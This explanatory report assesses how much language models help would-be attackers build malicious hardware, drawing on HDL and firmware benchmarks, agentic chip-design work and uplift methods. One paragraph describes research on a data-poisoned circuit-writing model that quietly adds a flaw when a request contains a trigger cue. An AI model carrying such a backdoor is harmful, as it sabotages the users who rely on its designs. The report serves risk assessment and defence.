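# How much do language models lower the barrier to malicious hardware design?

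## What malicious hardware is and what counts as uplift

Malicious hardware is electronic equipment that someone has built or altered to work against the people who use it. It ranges from a few extra logic gates inside a processor to a USB stick that types its own commands into a computer. Adding the gates requires a trained circuit designer and some access to the process of making the chip, while anyone can buy the stick.

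Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write circuit descriptions and device software on request. This might let people build harmful hardware that they could not have built before. How much a model improves their chances depends on how hardware is made, which steps an attacker has to complete, and what the same attacker could have done without the model.

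### From specification to chip

A digital chip starts as a specification, which sets out what the chip must do, how it connects to other parts, and its limits on speed, area and power. Engineers turn the specification into code in a hardware description language (HDL) such as Verilog. HDL code looks like a computer program, but it describes a circuit, whose parts all operate at once. Most of it is written at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data moves between storage elements on each tick of the chip's clock.

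Engineers then simulate the RTL code by running it on test inputs in software and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Once the outputs match, a synthesis program converts the code into logic gates and the connections between them. Other programs place the gates on the chip, draw the wires and check that signals arrive in time. Engineers call all this software electronic design automation (EDA) tools. The final output is a layout file, usually in GDSII format, which gives the exact shapes the factory must manufacture. Sending this file to the factory is called tape-out. After fabrication, the chip is packaged and tested.

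Engineers check the design at every stage, because a mistake that reaches the factory can mean paying for a second round of manufacturing. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) attributes 60 to 70 percent of the cost and schedule of developing a chip to checking. It cites a 2024 industry survey in which project teams at their peak had more engineers checking (over 14 on average) than designing (about 12).

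An attacker who wants to hide something in a chip has to get it past many people and tools, but these mostly check for accidental errors. Simulation can miss behaviour that is hard to reach, as Zheng and colleagues note, and no single measure of test coverage can show that the checking is complete. A malicious circuit that stays dormant during testing could therefore go undetected.

### Hardware that can change after manufacture

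A designer can avoid chip fabrication by using an FPGA, a chip whose circuit its owner can reconfigure after manufacture. A vendor makes the chip and hardware designers supply the circuit that runs on it, a division of labour that *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) contrasts with the usual supply chain. The designer still writes RTL code and runs synthesis, but then loads the result onto an existing chip. Tape-out, which means sending a design to be fabricated, adds cost, fixed deadlines and restricted access to tools and manufacturing processes, according to *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a scheme at five European universities in which students make real chips. The scheme also uses FPGAs to test designs before fabrication, since a design that works in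 simulation may still fail with real software and peripherals.

A microcontroller is a small, complete computer on one chip, found in devices such as keyboards and memory sticks. Its circuit is fixed, so the designer supplies only the firmware, the stored software that directly controls a device's hardware. Writing firmware is much closer to ordinary programming than designing a circuit is, though the programmer still has to know how the particular chip and its connections behave.

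These differences affect how easily a flaw can be fixed. A flaw in a fabricated chip is built into its transistors and wires, which no update can move. *Hardware Security Failure Scenarios*, written for the US standards agency NIST (Mell and Bojanova, 2024), describes many hardware bugs as "hard-coded onto silicon". Unless software can work around the faulty part, the maker has to correct the layout, pay for new chips and replace the ones already sold. Firmware usually sits in rewritable memory, so a maker can often send out a correction, although some devices have no way to receive one. The owner of an FPGA can reload its circuit but cannot alter the silicon underneath. Attackers face the same limits, since they cannot patch a hidden circuit that fails to work in the finished chip.

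### Trojans, USB devices and implants

A hardware trojan is a deliberate hidden change to a circuit. It usually lies dormant until some condition, called the trigger, activates its harmful effect, called the payload. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) describes triggers that come from inside or outside the system and payloads that change or leak values. Other payloads slow the chip down or stop it working. Few design companies own a factory, and many outsource other stages, so a chip passes through several organisations before it reaches a customer. Someone at any of them might be able to insert a trojan. Only intent separates a trojan from a bad mistake, so an accusation is hard to prove from the circuit alone.

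A malicious USB device looks like an ordinary accessory but attacks the computer it is plugged into. Its electronics may be standard, with only the firmware being malicious. For instance, computers generally accept input from any keyboard, so a device that identifies itself as a keyboard can type whatever its maker chose.

A hardware implant is a device or component that someone secretly adds to equipment or a network, such as a small computer left in an office and connected to its network. *Hardware Additions* (2018), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, covers both computer accessories and added devices. It distinguishes them from ordinary memory sticks that merely carry infected files, because the added hardware brings new functions that an attacker can abuse.

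A language model's skills are more relevant to some of these families than to others. Writing good RTL code matters for a trojan but is nearly irrelevant to a USB device, which depends mainly on its firmware. For an implant, the hardest part may be getting into the building to install it.

### What an attacker has to do

Whatever the device, an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets through all of these steps:

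1. Understand the target well enough to know what change would do harm.
2. Make the change, in a circuit, in firmware or by adding a part.
3. Test that it works, and that the equipment still does its normal job.
4. Get it into the product or the place.
5. Stay undetected for as long as the attack needs.
6. Have an effect on the target.

Buying a finished USB device completes step 2 and probably most of step 3. Putting a trojan in a commercial chip requires access to the design or the factory, and the trojan must then go undetected in the checks before fabrication and the tests after it. A model that writes RTL code well helps an attacker make the change and perhaps test it, but that doesn't necessarily make the whole attack more likely by the same amount.

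Research on software attacks suggests that AI helps attackers more with some activities than with others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine attack scenarios and estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the risk in seven. In its models, more of the help came in three categories of attacker activity than in the other eleven, with no consistent pattern of favouring low-skill or high-skill attackers. The estimates are tentative, and the paper recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions. They are also a poor guide to hardware, because most of the 108 hardware weaknesses that Mell and Bojanova examined in a public catalogue do not apply to software.

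### Uplift and its comparison

Uplift is the rise in a person's chance of success with a model, compared with the same person using everything else already available:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

Suppose a hobbyist has a 5 percent chance of building a working malicious device within six months using books and web searches, and a 12 percent chance if they also use a language model. The uplift is 7 percentage points. That number depends on the deadline, the budget and the definition of "working", so a claim about uplift means little unless it specifies all three.

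The number can also be negative if a model gives confident but wrong advice that wastes months of the hobbyist's time. Partly for that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the neutral term "treatment effect" instead of "uplift". It also documents how loosely people use "uplift". The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI safety institute defines it in terms of bad actors and harmful tasks.

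Disagreements about uplift are mostly about the second term of the formula, what a person can do without a model. That person still has search engines, textbooks, open-source designs, EDA tools and shops, and a comparison that leaves these out overstates the uplift. For chips, these resources are considerable. Pezzarossa and colleagues report that in spring 2026, twenty students at the Technical University of Denmark used open-source tools to take a chip of 10 square millimetres from RTL code to a layout file that passed the standard checks. They sent it for fabrication in a slot that cost about €15,000. Neither the tools nor the fabrication service requires a language model, but the students had already taken two semesters of digital electronics and put a processor on an FPGA.

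The chance of success without a language model is even higher for USB devices and implants, because commercial and open-source products already offer functions such as keystroke injection and network tapping, according to MITRE ATT&CK. If a product gives its buyer a 90 percent chance of having a working device, a model can raise that chance by at most 10 percentage points.

Work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where the measurement of uplift is further along, shows how much the comparison matters. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write attack plans, some with a model and some with only public tools. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated model-assisted plans on a par with expert instruction,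 but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. A reader who saw only the model-assisted plans could have overestimated the uplift. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) had earlier argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that misuse should be judged by "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what already exists. They judged the marginal risk of openly released models to be low for one kind of misuse and considerable for another.

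The baseline for measuring uplift also changes over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, points out that a control group with ordinary internet access may get a model's help without asking for it, because search engines now build AI into their results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* avoids this problem for biological and chemical threats by comparing against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That baseline suits a question about language models as a class. For a question about what one new release adds, the baseline should include the models people already have, which will usually make the measured uplift smaller.

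### Novices, experts and poisoned models

An average can obscure whether novices or experts benefit. A novice whose chance of success rises from almost nothing to something appreciable is a new potential attacker. An expert who could already do the job might now finish in a week instead of a month. The expert's uplift under the formula is close to zero, because the chance of success was already close to one. It is no longer negligible if the deadline was tight or if the expert uses the saved time for further attempts.

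*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes this distinction for software attacks. The models it tested complied with most requests, but people needed existing technical knowledge to use the answers. The paper therefore concluded that the models sped up known techniques but did little to widen the pool of attackers. Its scores are out of date, but the distinction is still the right one. OpenAI uses it in its tiers for CBRN risk, placing minor help to experts in the lowest tier and meaningful help to novices in the next.

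There is less agreement on who counts as a novice. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and maximum background for each field. In chemistry, for example, participants needed at least one college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The Danish students might count as novices under OpenAI's definition, though few people would call someone who has put a processor on an FPGA a novice. Finding out whether models help true beginners with hardware requires experiments on people, and a result for either beginners or more experienced students does not carry over to the other group.

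Bad outcomes that become slightly more likely should not all count equally. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes setting misuse limits based on expected harm, and separates the harm that would occur without AI from the harm that AI adds. On that measure, a small uplift for very many people, or for one person with access to an important chip, could matter more than a large uplift for a hobbyist.

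A separate literature covers models that are themselves compromised. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) studies a case in which an adversary slips malicious examples into the data used to adapt a circuit-writing model. The model then behaves normally until a request contains a certain cue, when it adds a flaw the user didn't ask for. The user is the victim in this case, whereas uplift concerns a person who uses a model to do harm. The two kinds of paper are easy to confuse because both discuss language models and hardware trojans, but a high success rate for a poisoned model is not evidence about what a would-be attacker could build.

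### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as writing a circuit to a specification, with automatic scoring. A common score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes its tests. Some benchmarks test agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools and correct their own work. A benchmark can show that a model is able to produce working code, but without human participants it can't show that the model improves anyone's chances of success. Low scores may also understate a model's ability. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound because better tools and methods may improve the results.

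Research demonstrations can prove that specialists can get a model to insert a trojan into a design. They provide little evidence of how often other people would succeed, because the specialists use their own judgement to decide what to ask for and which results to keep.

Randomized trials come closest to measuring uplift directly. The same person can't make a first attempt at a task both with and without a model, so experimenters randomly assign people to the two conditions and compare the groups. The result may not hold for other people, tasks or versions of the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a trial as small as 30 people per group will usually miss a moderate effect.

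Studies of trojans in fabricated chips, and records of real attacks with USB devices and implants, mostly don't involve language models. They provide evidence about the other term of the formula, what attackers can already do, and about the steps that come after the code is written. The attack records are incomplete because they include only the cases that somebody noticed and made public.

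## Tests of how well models design digital circuits

In 2026, models' scores on benchmarks of HDL code range from almost zero to above 95 percent, depending mostly on how large the circuits are and how much help the model gets from tools and from the people who wrote the test.

### How an HDL benchmark works

Each task starts from a written specification, which names the circuit's inputs and outputs and describes its behaviour. A simple one might ask for a counter that goes up by one on each clock tick and returns to zero after nine. The model writes the circuit, usually in Verilog, and a compiler rejects the code if it breaks the language's rules. A simulation then compares the circuit's outputs with those of a correct reference circuit. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested each circuit on hand-written edge cases and more than 1,000 random inputs.

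A formal equivalence check uses mathematical methods to establish whether the generated circuit and the reference behave identically, including on inputs that a simulation misses. *RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such checks for designs that came without test files.

Both methods need a standard to compare the circuit against, which a benchmark provides. A person who wants a new circuit has to write the tests, and must first know how the circuit should behave.

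Results usually take the form of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 20 percent. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 56 of those picks contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78 percent. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

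The same model can score 20 percent or 78 percent depending on k, the number of attempts it is allowed. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can pick out the working circuit, which can be hard without the benchmark's tests.

### Short circuits

VerilogEval, which appeared in 2023, set the pattern for these tests. Its second version has 156 tasks, and the code averages about 16 lines. The second version of RTLLM, a similar suite, has 50 designs that average about 46 lines.

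VerilogEval and RTLLM are no longer very informative about the best systems. Yu and colleagues note that MAGE, in which several agents write, test and repair the code, passes more than 95 percent of VerilogEval. Models working alone score lower. Wang and colleagues measured 82.1 percent on VerilogEval and 74.2 percent on RTLLM for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anthropic's lightweight Claude Haiku 4.5 came close, with 79.5 and 74.0 percent. Some of the remaining failures occur because a few of the tasks contain mistakes.

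In *From Natural Language to Silicon*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 202 tasks from these two suites to find out which hardware language suits models best. They tested three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4) in six languages. In Verilog, 83 to 88 percent of the circuits passed simulation after up to two rounds of repair by the model. In C, which many more people know, only 3 to 10 percent passed. Most of the C failures occurred because the software that converts C into a circuit produced connections that the standard tests could not use. Within most of the languages, switching models changed the pass rate by a factor of less than 1.25.

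The 83 to 88 percent is closer to what a competent engineer could expect on small circuits than to what a beginner could, because the models received precise specifications written by specialists and the suites' own tests showed when a repair was necessary. Fu and colleagues present the result as progress towards hardware design by people with no hardware expertise, but no such people took part in the study.

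Very small models can also write small circuits. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on Apple computers. On 50 tasks such as adders, counters and traffic-light controllers, an average of 51.8 percent of the outputs passed simulation. The workflow mattered as much as the model. With ordinary prompts, none of the early outputs was valid Verilog. Giving the models the exact names and connections they had to use, then cleaning up the code automatically, raised the share of valid outputs to 60 percent. The smallest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, eventually matched one seven times its size.

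The circuits in that study were tiny, averaging between 3.5 and 12.1 logic cells depending on the model. Even so, the models struggled with state machines, circuits that move between a fixed set of conditions as a traffic light does. They kept making the same kinds of mistake after the software reported where the circuit went wrong. These results are not evidence about frontier models. Models of this size matter for misuse because anyone can run them privately, without a provider monitoring their use, but the results suggest they would make little progress on complicated circuits.

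### Larger designs and existing code

Yu and colleagues released ChipBench in early 2026 as an attempt to make test tasks more like industrial work. It has 44 modules, the named blocks into which engineers divide a design. They average 62 lines, and nine come from open-source processors. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, completed two of those nine (22.22 percent). Even with ten attempts, no model completed more than two. If the failures had been random mistakes, more attempts should have produced more successes, so the models seem to have lacked something the other seven modules required.

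There were only nine blocks, so one more success would have added 11 percentage points. The overall scores are also fragile. Claude Opus 4.5's overall score of 30.7 percent is the mean of three category scores, so the six modules that use other modules count as much as the 29 that stand alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.1 percent, below the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 8.2 percent. That gap looks more like a problem with the output format or test settings than a difference in skill.

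ChipBench also tested debugging. The researchers planted 89 faults in working circuits, told the model that the code contained an error, and asked for a corrected version. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 47.5 percent at the first attempt, compared with its 30.7 percent for writing circuits. Nine of the 13 models did better at debugging than at writing circuits and four did worse, so Yu and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that models are consistently better at debugging. Giving the models recordings of the circuit's signals, which human engineers depend on to find faults, lowered their scores more often than it raised them.

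RTL-BenchLS is much larger, with over 17,000 cases, and includes whole projects as well as single modules. For whole projects, Wang and colleagues count the share of test points passed, because the share of projects in which everything works is close to zero for many models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest results overall:

| Task given to GPT-5.6 Sol | Single module | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
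| Write the design from a specification | 74.2% | 20.8% |
| Fill in a missing part | 53.3% | 37.5% |
| Find or fix a fault | 63.2% | 34.5% |

When models write a design from scratch, their scores are fairly high below 100 lines and fall quickly above 200. Design size matters less when they fill in a missing part or fix a fault, presumably because they still have little code to write. Trojans are usually small additions to large designs, so these two tasks are more informative about misuse than writing from scratch.

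Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, beat the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the three whole-project tasks. Wang and colleagues used the still newer GPT-6.1 Sol to judge some of the answers but did not report its score on the tasks.

Models do worse on the hard suites than on the easy ones because errors accumulate over longer designs. According to Yu and colleagues, the older suites consist of self-contained modules of 10 to 76 lines, mostly taken from coding contests, whereas industrial modules typically exceed 10,000 lines and depend on one another. If a model had a 90 percent chance of getting each small block right, and the errors were independent, it would get ten blocks right only 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). The blocks would then still have to fit together. In the whole-project tasks of RTL-BenchLS, many of the designs did not compile.

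That arithmetic assumes that the model never goes back to correct an error. Agents can, at least in principle.

### Agents with tools

Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP), a 2025 benchmark, has 783 tasks, some of which are for agents. In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) tested five models on both the agentic and non-agentic tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest single-attempt score on the non-agentic tasks, at 58.6 percent.

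On the agent tasks, the researchers compared models that received all the files at once with models that had to find the files, edit them and run a compiler and simulator themselves. The results were mixed. Tools lowered Gemini's score from 47.4 to 42.4 percent and that of Kimi K2.5, an open model, from 34.1 to 21.7 percent, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's from 36.7 to 43.5 percent and GPT Codex-5.3's from 42.0 to 45.7 percent. Yubeaton and colleagues stress that a basic agent often does worse than a plain model, but they base this partly on comparing scores from the two different sets of tasks.

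Changing the instructions helped more than adding tools. When the researchers told the agent to read every file, plan its changes and check them before finishing, Gemini's score returned to 47.6 percent. Adding two more checking programs made almost no difference. Running a simulation was the best sign of success. Under the new instructions, Gemini ran simulations in 64 percent of its correct attempts and 41 percent of its incorrect ones. Simulation probably helps, but the model may also be more likely to simulate when it already has a promising circuit. The open model GLM-4.7 ran simulations in 97 percent of its attempts and still scored well below Gemini, often repeating the checks without improving the design.

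These models are no longer current, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which also had tools, passed only about a fifth of the test points when it wrote whole projects for RTL-BenchLS.

### From a page of text to a processor

Agents have designed complete processors, which is surprising given those scores. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, December 2025), an engineer still had to guide the agent, particularly during debugging and synthesis. Three months later, the company Verkor reported in *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) that its agent had designed a processor with no human help. The agent was given a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor that follows RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. In 12 hours it wrote the RTL code and the tests, corrected its mistakes and produced a layout file.

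The processor reached a clock speed of 1.48 GHz against a target of 1.6 GHz, and Verkor compares its performance with that of an Intel Celeron laptop chip from 2011. Both the speed and the performance are software estimates, since nobody has manufactured the design. No factory could make the chip from this layout, because it uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process.

Unlike in most benchmark tasks, the agent could compare its design's behaviour step by step with that of Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor. Design Conductor also ran for half a day and processed tens of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, whereas Wang and colleagues stopped their agents after 30 or 60 minutes. A five-stage processor is also a textbook design, and *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges the objection that the underlying models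 may have seen open RISC-V processors in training.

The second version of the agent partly answers it. In about 80 hours it designed an accelerator for TurboQuant, which compresses the working memory of language models. There must be far fewer public examples of such accelerators to copy.

Krishna and colleagues report that an agent sometimes read Verilog as if its lines ran one after another, and once concluded that fewer lines of code would make the circuit faster. It also made poor design choices that took a lot of work to undo. The requirements had to be very exact. Without a stated limit on clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. The company believes that experienced architects will remain critical for guiding such systems. This view deserves some weight because the company also promotes the idea that agents can do most of the other work.

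Hsu later did something similar alone and cheaply, as described in *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*. The work used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a little help from Claude Opus 4.6, on an ordinary consumer subscription and one desktop computer. The agent designed two simple RISC-V processors and took them to layout files with open-source EDA tools. It also took one of them through the ASAP7 process twice, at different speed targets. The four runs took 2 hours 34 minutes and used $9.80 worth of model time. Each finished design passed all 40 tests in a standard instruction test suite, including in a simulation of the final gates.

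Hsu ran each case only once and had nothing manufactured. Hsu's processors, unlike Verkor's, lacked multiplication. In an earlier set of ten runs, the agent's RTL code contained an average of 2.8 bugs per run, although every run eventually produced a layout that met the manufacturing rules. Hsu wrote specifications of 50 to 100 lines, including the checks each design had to pass, which a beginner probably couldn't have done.

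The access barrier to this kind of work has clearly fallen, as Hsu argues, but it is harder to say how much of the fall is due to models. Open-source RISC-V processors are free to download, and Hsu's agent started its ASAP7 runs from an existing configuration for a processor of the same type. Someone who wanted a layout of a small RISC-V processor could have got one without a model. The Danish students, with two semesters of electronics, had done comparable work with open-source tools, and their chips went to a factory. A model is more likely to help someone who wants a circuit that nobody has published.

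### FPGAs and timing

A design for an FPGA doesn't have to be manufactured, so evidence from FPGAs is more relevant to what an individual could build and use. Fu and colleagues ran every circuit that passed simulation through software that fits it onto a small Lattice FPGA, which comes on a board costing about $10. The software succeeded for 86.5 percent of the models' circuits across all six languages, but only 68.7 percent of the human-written reference circuits.

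The models' circuits were simpler, and therefore more likely to fit on a very small chip, but they were not better engineered. On an FPGA with about 17 times the capacity, the two groups had similar results, at 95.6 and 92.3 percent.

The Verilog tasks can be followed from a written description to a completed FPGA layout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 160 of the 202 (79 percent), GPT-5.4 completed 147, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview completed 141. Once a circuit worked in simulation, fitting it to the chip was a comparatively small obstacle. But the tasks, which came from VerilogEval and RTLLM, were short, and a pass meant that the software had finished without an error. The circuit did not have to reach any particular speed.

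Speed is a common problem in real FPGA work. A signal has to travel through the logic between two storage elements before the next clock tick, and if it arrives late, the circuit may store the wrong value. Ordinary functional simulation misses this because it checks the logic but ignores physical delays. Engineers find late signals in a timing report, after the software has placed the parts and routed the connections. Design Conductor's errors about speed would not have been corrected without such reports. A chatbot that only writes code has no access to them unless the user runs the tools and shares the results.

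*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) gave agents both that information and measurements from a physical board. Starting from a simple RISC-V processor, the agents wrote and checked changes intended to improve it. The recorded work included 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and 4 runs on the board. The agents did most of the technical labour, but a human set the goals, approved the work, decided when to stop and suggested major changes such as executing instructions out of order, which required knowing about that technique.

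### What chip companies do with models

Chip companies have gone further than any of the public benchmarks. OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes changes that the company's models made to its own AI chip, Jalapeño, and to designs by the chipmaker AMD. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on that work, the changes reduced the area of logic cells by about 13 percent in Jalapeño's vector unit and about 10 percent in its matrix unit. Engineers confirmed the improvements in the manufactured chip, which is better evidence than a layout file.

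For AMD, the models rewrote the RTL code of important blocks in a leading graphics processor that engineers had already optimized heavily. Measures of power, performance and area improved by up to 14 percent. OpenAI estimates that the work achieved about a year's normal progress in under five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a chip design that it recently sent for manufacture.

OpenAI began using GPT-4o on Jalapeño in early 2025. On ChipBench, GPT-4o passed about 10 percent of the circuit-writing tasks at the first attempt, and only one of the nine processor blocks. But models of that period still found improvements that the normal design process had missed. Engineers can keep the few suggestions that work and discard the rest, so a low benchmark score does little to limit what experts can get out of a model.

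The experts also had many other resources. OpenAI (2026) said its Jalapeño chip went from design to production in nine months, with its own models speeding up the work. According to Verdict, the semiconductor company Broadcom provided the chip's implementation and manufacturing, and Celestica helped with the boards and racks. At AMD, the models started from complete, working source code that outsiders can't normally see.

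Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, reported in October that OpenAI and Synopsys, a major supplier of EDA tools, were building a specialized model to operate those tools. If it works well, its users will need less expertise in running commercial EDA software. Whether it helps a lone attacker will depend partly on who can get the model and the licences for the software it operates.

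### How far the results carry over to misuse

A trojan designer's task differs from almost everything in these tests. The added circuit can be very small, well within the size models handle reliably, so writing it is unlikely to be the main difficulty. The designer also has to understand a large circuit that someone else wrote and change it without disrupting its normal operation. The closest public measurements are the project-level tests of filling in missing parts and fixing faults, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored a little over a third.

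Even those tasks differ from an attacker's. In a debugging test, the model is told that something is wrong and has to restore the intended behaviour, whereas an attacker wants to add behaviour that the owner did not intend and that the owner's checks will miss. None of the benchmarks here measures this ability, although researchers have separately asked models to insert trojans. A model could be good at repairing circuits but poor at hiding malicious behaviour in them, or the reverse.

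RTL-BenchLS also includes a test relevant to understanding other people's circuits. The model describes an existing circuit without quoting its code, then has to rebuild the circuit from that description. On the VerilogEval tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 64.1 percent this way, compared with 82.1 percent when it worked from the specification supplied. On the harder RTL-BenchLS modules, it scored 39.7 percent from its own descriptions and 54.1 percent from the specifications. The descriptions evidently leave out some important details, and an attacker who relied on one to choose where to make a change might not know enough to notice what was missing.

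The industrial results show what models can do for people who already have the source code, commercial tools, thorough tests and colleagues who can recognize a bad suggestion. An employee of a chip company who decided to sabotage a design might have most of these, and a model would mainly save that person time, as it would for other experts. An outsider has none of them, and better RTL code from a model would not provide AMD's source files or a way to put the altered version back.

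None of these studies compared people using a model with similar people working without one, so none measures uplift. The people most likely to benefit greatly are those who know some electronics, can't write HDL and want a modest custom circuit on an FPGA. A model could replace months of study for them, provided they can specify the circuit precisely and recognize when it works.

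## Tests of how well models write firmware for real devices

Small malicious devices depend mainly on their firmware, and models are better at writing firmware than at designing large circuits. In one recent test, the best model wrote working firmware for 98 percent of tasks when it could try its code on a simulated device. All the tests involve ordinary jobs, such as reading a thermometer or controlling a pump.

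### Why firmware that compiles can still fail

A programmer writes firmware on an ordinary computer, compiles it into instructions for the microcontroller, and copies them onto the device. The compiler checks that the code follows the rules of the language, but it has no information about which components are connected to the microcontroller's pins or how they behave.

Many faults therefore appear only when the device runs. Firmware configures a component by writing numbers into its registers, small storage cells whose bits switch functions on and off, and one wrong bit can leave a sensor in the wrong mode. Some components fail if commands arrive in the wrong order or too soon after power-on. Pressing a button may raise or lower the voltage on a pin, depending on the wiring, and code that assumes the wrong one will read a press as a release. Timing can be very strict. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara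 and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radio tag whose timer is off by half a percent. The code compiles and runs without an error, but the receiver rejects the packets.

Fixing compiler errors may produce few additional working programs. *EmbedAgent* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) passed the compiler's messages back to DeepSeek-R1 for one round of repair. The share of programs with syntax errors fell from 34.1 to 3.2 percent, but the share that worked rose only from 21.4 to 27.8 percent.

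### Early results on simple tasks

Those programs came from EmbedBench, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues first released in 2025. It has 126 cases built from nine kinds of component, including lights, buttons, digit displays and small motors. A simulator operates the virtual controls and checks that the components respond correctly.

On Arduino, a family of boards and software popular with hobbyists, the best of the ten models tested solved 55.6 percent of the cases when given the wiring and 50.0 percent when it also had to design the wiring. The models then had to move working Arduino projects to two other platforms. The best score was 73.8 percent on the Raspberry Pi Pico, programmed in a version of Python, but 29.4 percent on the ESP32, programmed with its maker's toolkit, ESP-IDF.

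About 42 percent of the ESP-IDF programs contained syntax errors, such as calls to functions that did not exist in the specified version of the toolkit. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training on ESP-IDF code. On Arduino the mistakes were more basic. A button's contacts bounce briefly when it is pressed, and a program that doesn't account for this counts one press as several. Hobbyists usually learn to handle this early on, but it caused about 40 percent of the errors in tasks with buttons.

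The ten models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores are mainly useful as a starting point for measuring progress.

### Letting an agent test its own work

In November 2026, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmbedGym*, published a much larger test, with 598 tasks, 41 kinds of component and six combinations of microcontroller and toolkit. Eight models attempted every task under three conditions:

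| What the agent could do | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Compile its code | 79.9% |
| Also run the code on a simulated device and read its text output | 80.8% |
| Also change the inputs and inspect the components | 89.1% |

In the first condition, 99.7 percent of the programs compiled, but a fifth of those then failed. Letting the agents read the device's output hardly helped, because it led them to fix 7.1 percent of the tasks but break another 6.1 percent.

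In one task, for example, the firmware had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and visible light, but the agent set a wrong bit and the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode. The ultraviolet reading was zero, which is normal indoors, so the agent concluded that its code worked. When it could simulate ultraviolet light and the reading stayed at zero, it found and corrected the fault.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score. It passed about 93 percent of the tasks with only the compiler and 98.2 percent with full access to the simulated device, at about 3 cents per task. The researchers had used this model to build the benchmark, which may have inflated its score, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which they had not used, still passed at least 93 percent of the tasks on every platform.

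Open models gained the most from interactive testing. Muse Glimmer 30B's score rose from 79 to 96 percent on one Arduino board and from 27 to 51 percent on Zephyr, an operating system for small devices that is common in industry.

To test whether simulation results hold on real devices, Zhao and colleagues copied 60 of the programs onto physical boards, and 59 behaved as they had in simulation. The other program failed in simulation but worked on the board, because the board had a clone of the specified sensor that lacked one of the original's restrictions. The sample is small, but it suggests an agent can do much of its debugging in simulation, before anyone buys a component.

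The researchers examined 501 tasks that agents still failed with full access. In almost all of them, the agent had run tests with changing inputs. In 43 percent of the failures, the agent missed a fault that was visible in its own results. In another 35 percent, it had tried only normal inputs, not the case that failed. In most of the rest, the agent ran out of steps or money.

### Weaker models and real radios

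*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco et al., 2026) looked more closely at whether agents can tell when they have finished. It gave seven models five control tasks on a simulated ESP32. In the easiest, the firmware had to start a pump when a tank's level fell below 30, stop it above 80, and leave it unchanged in between. It also had to stop the pump if the sensor sent no readings for more than a second. An agent that tests only the two thresholds can wrongly conclude that its firmware is correct.

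GPT-5.4 passed 13 of 15 runs with a single blind attempt and 14 of 15 when it could test its own work, so it hardly needed the feedback. The open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed only 4 of 15 in both conditions, but 10 of 15 when it was shown what had failed in the hidden tests, so it could apparently repair faults that it couldn't find. With 15 runs per condition, even that difference could be partly due to chance. The tasks also tested little besides control logic, because the simulator sent sensor readings as lines of text and left out the wiring and registers.

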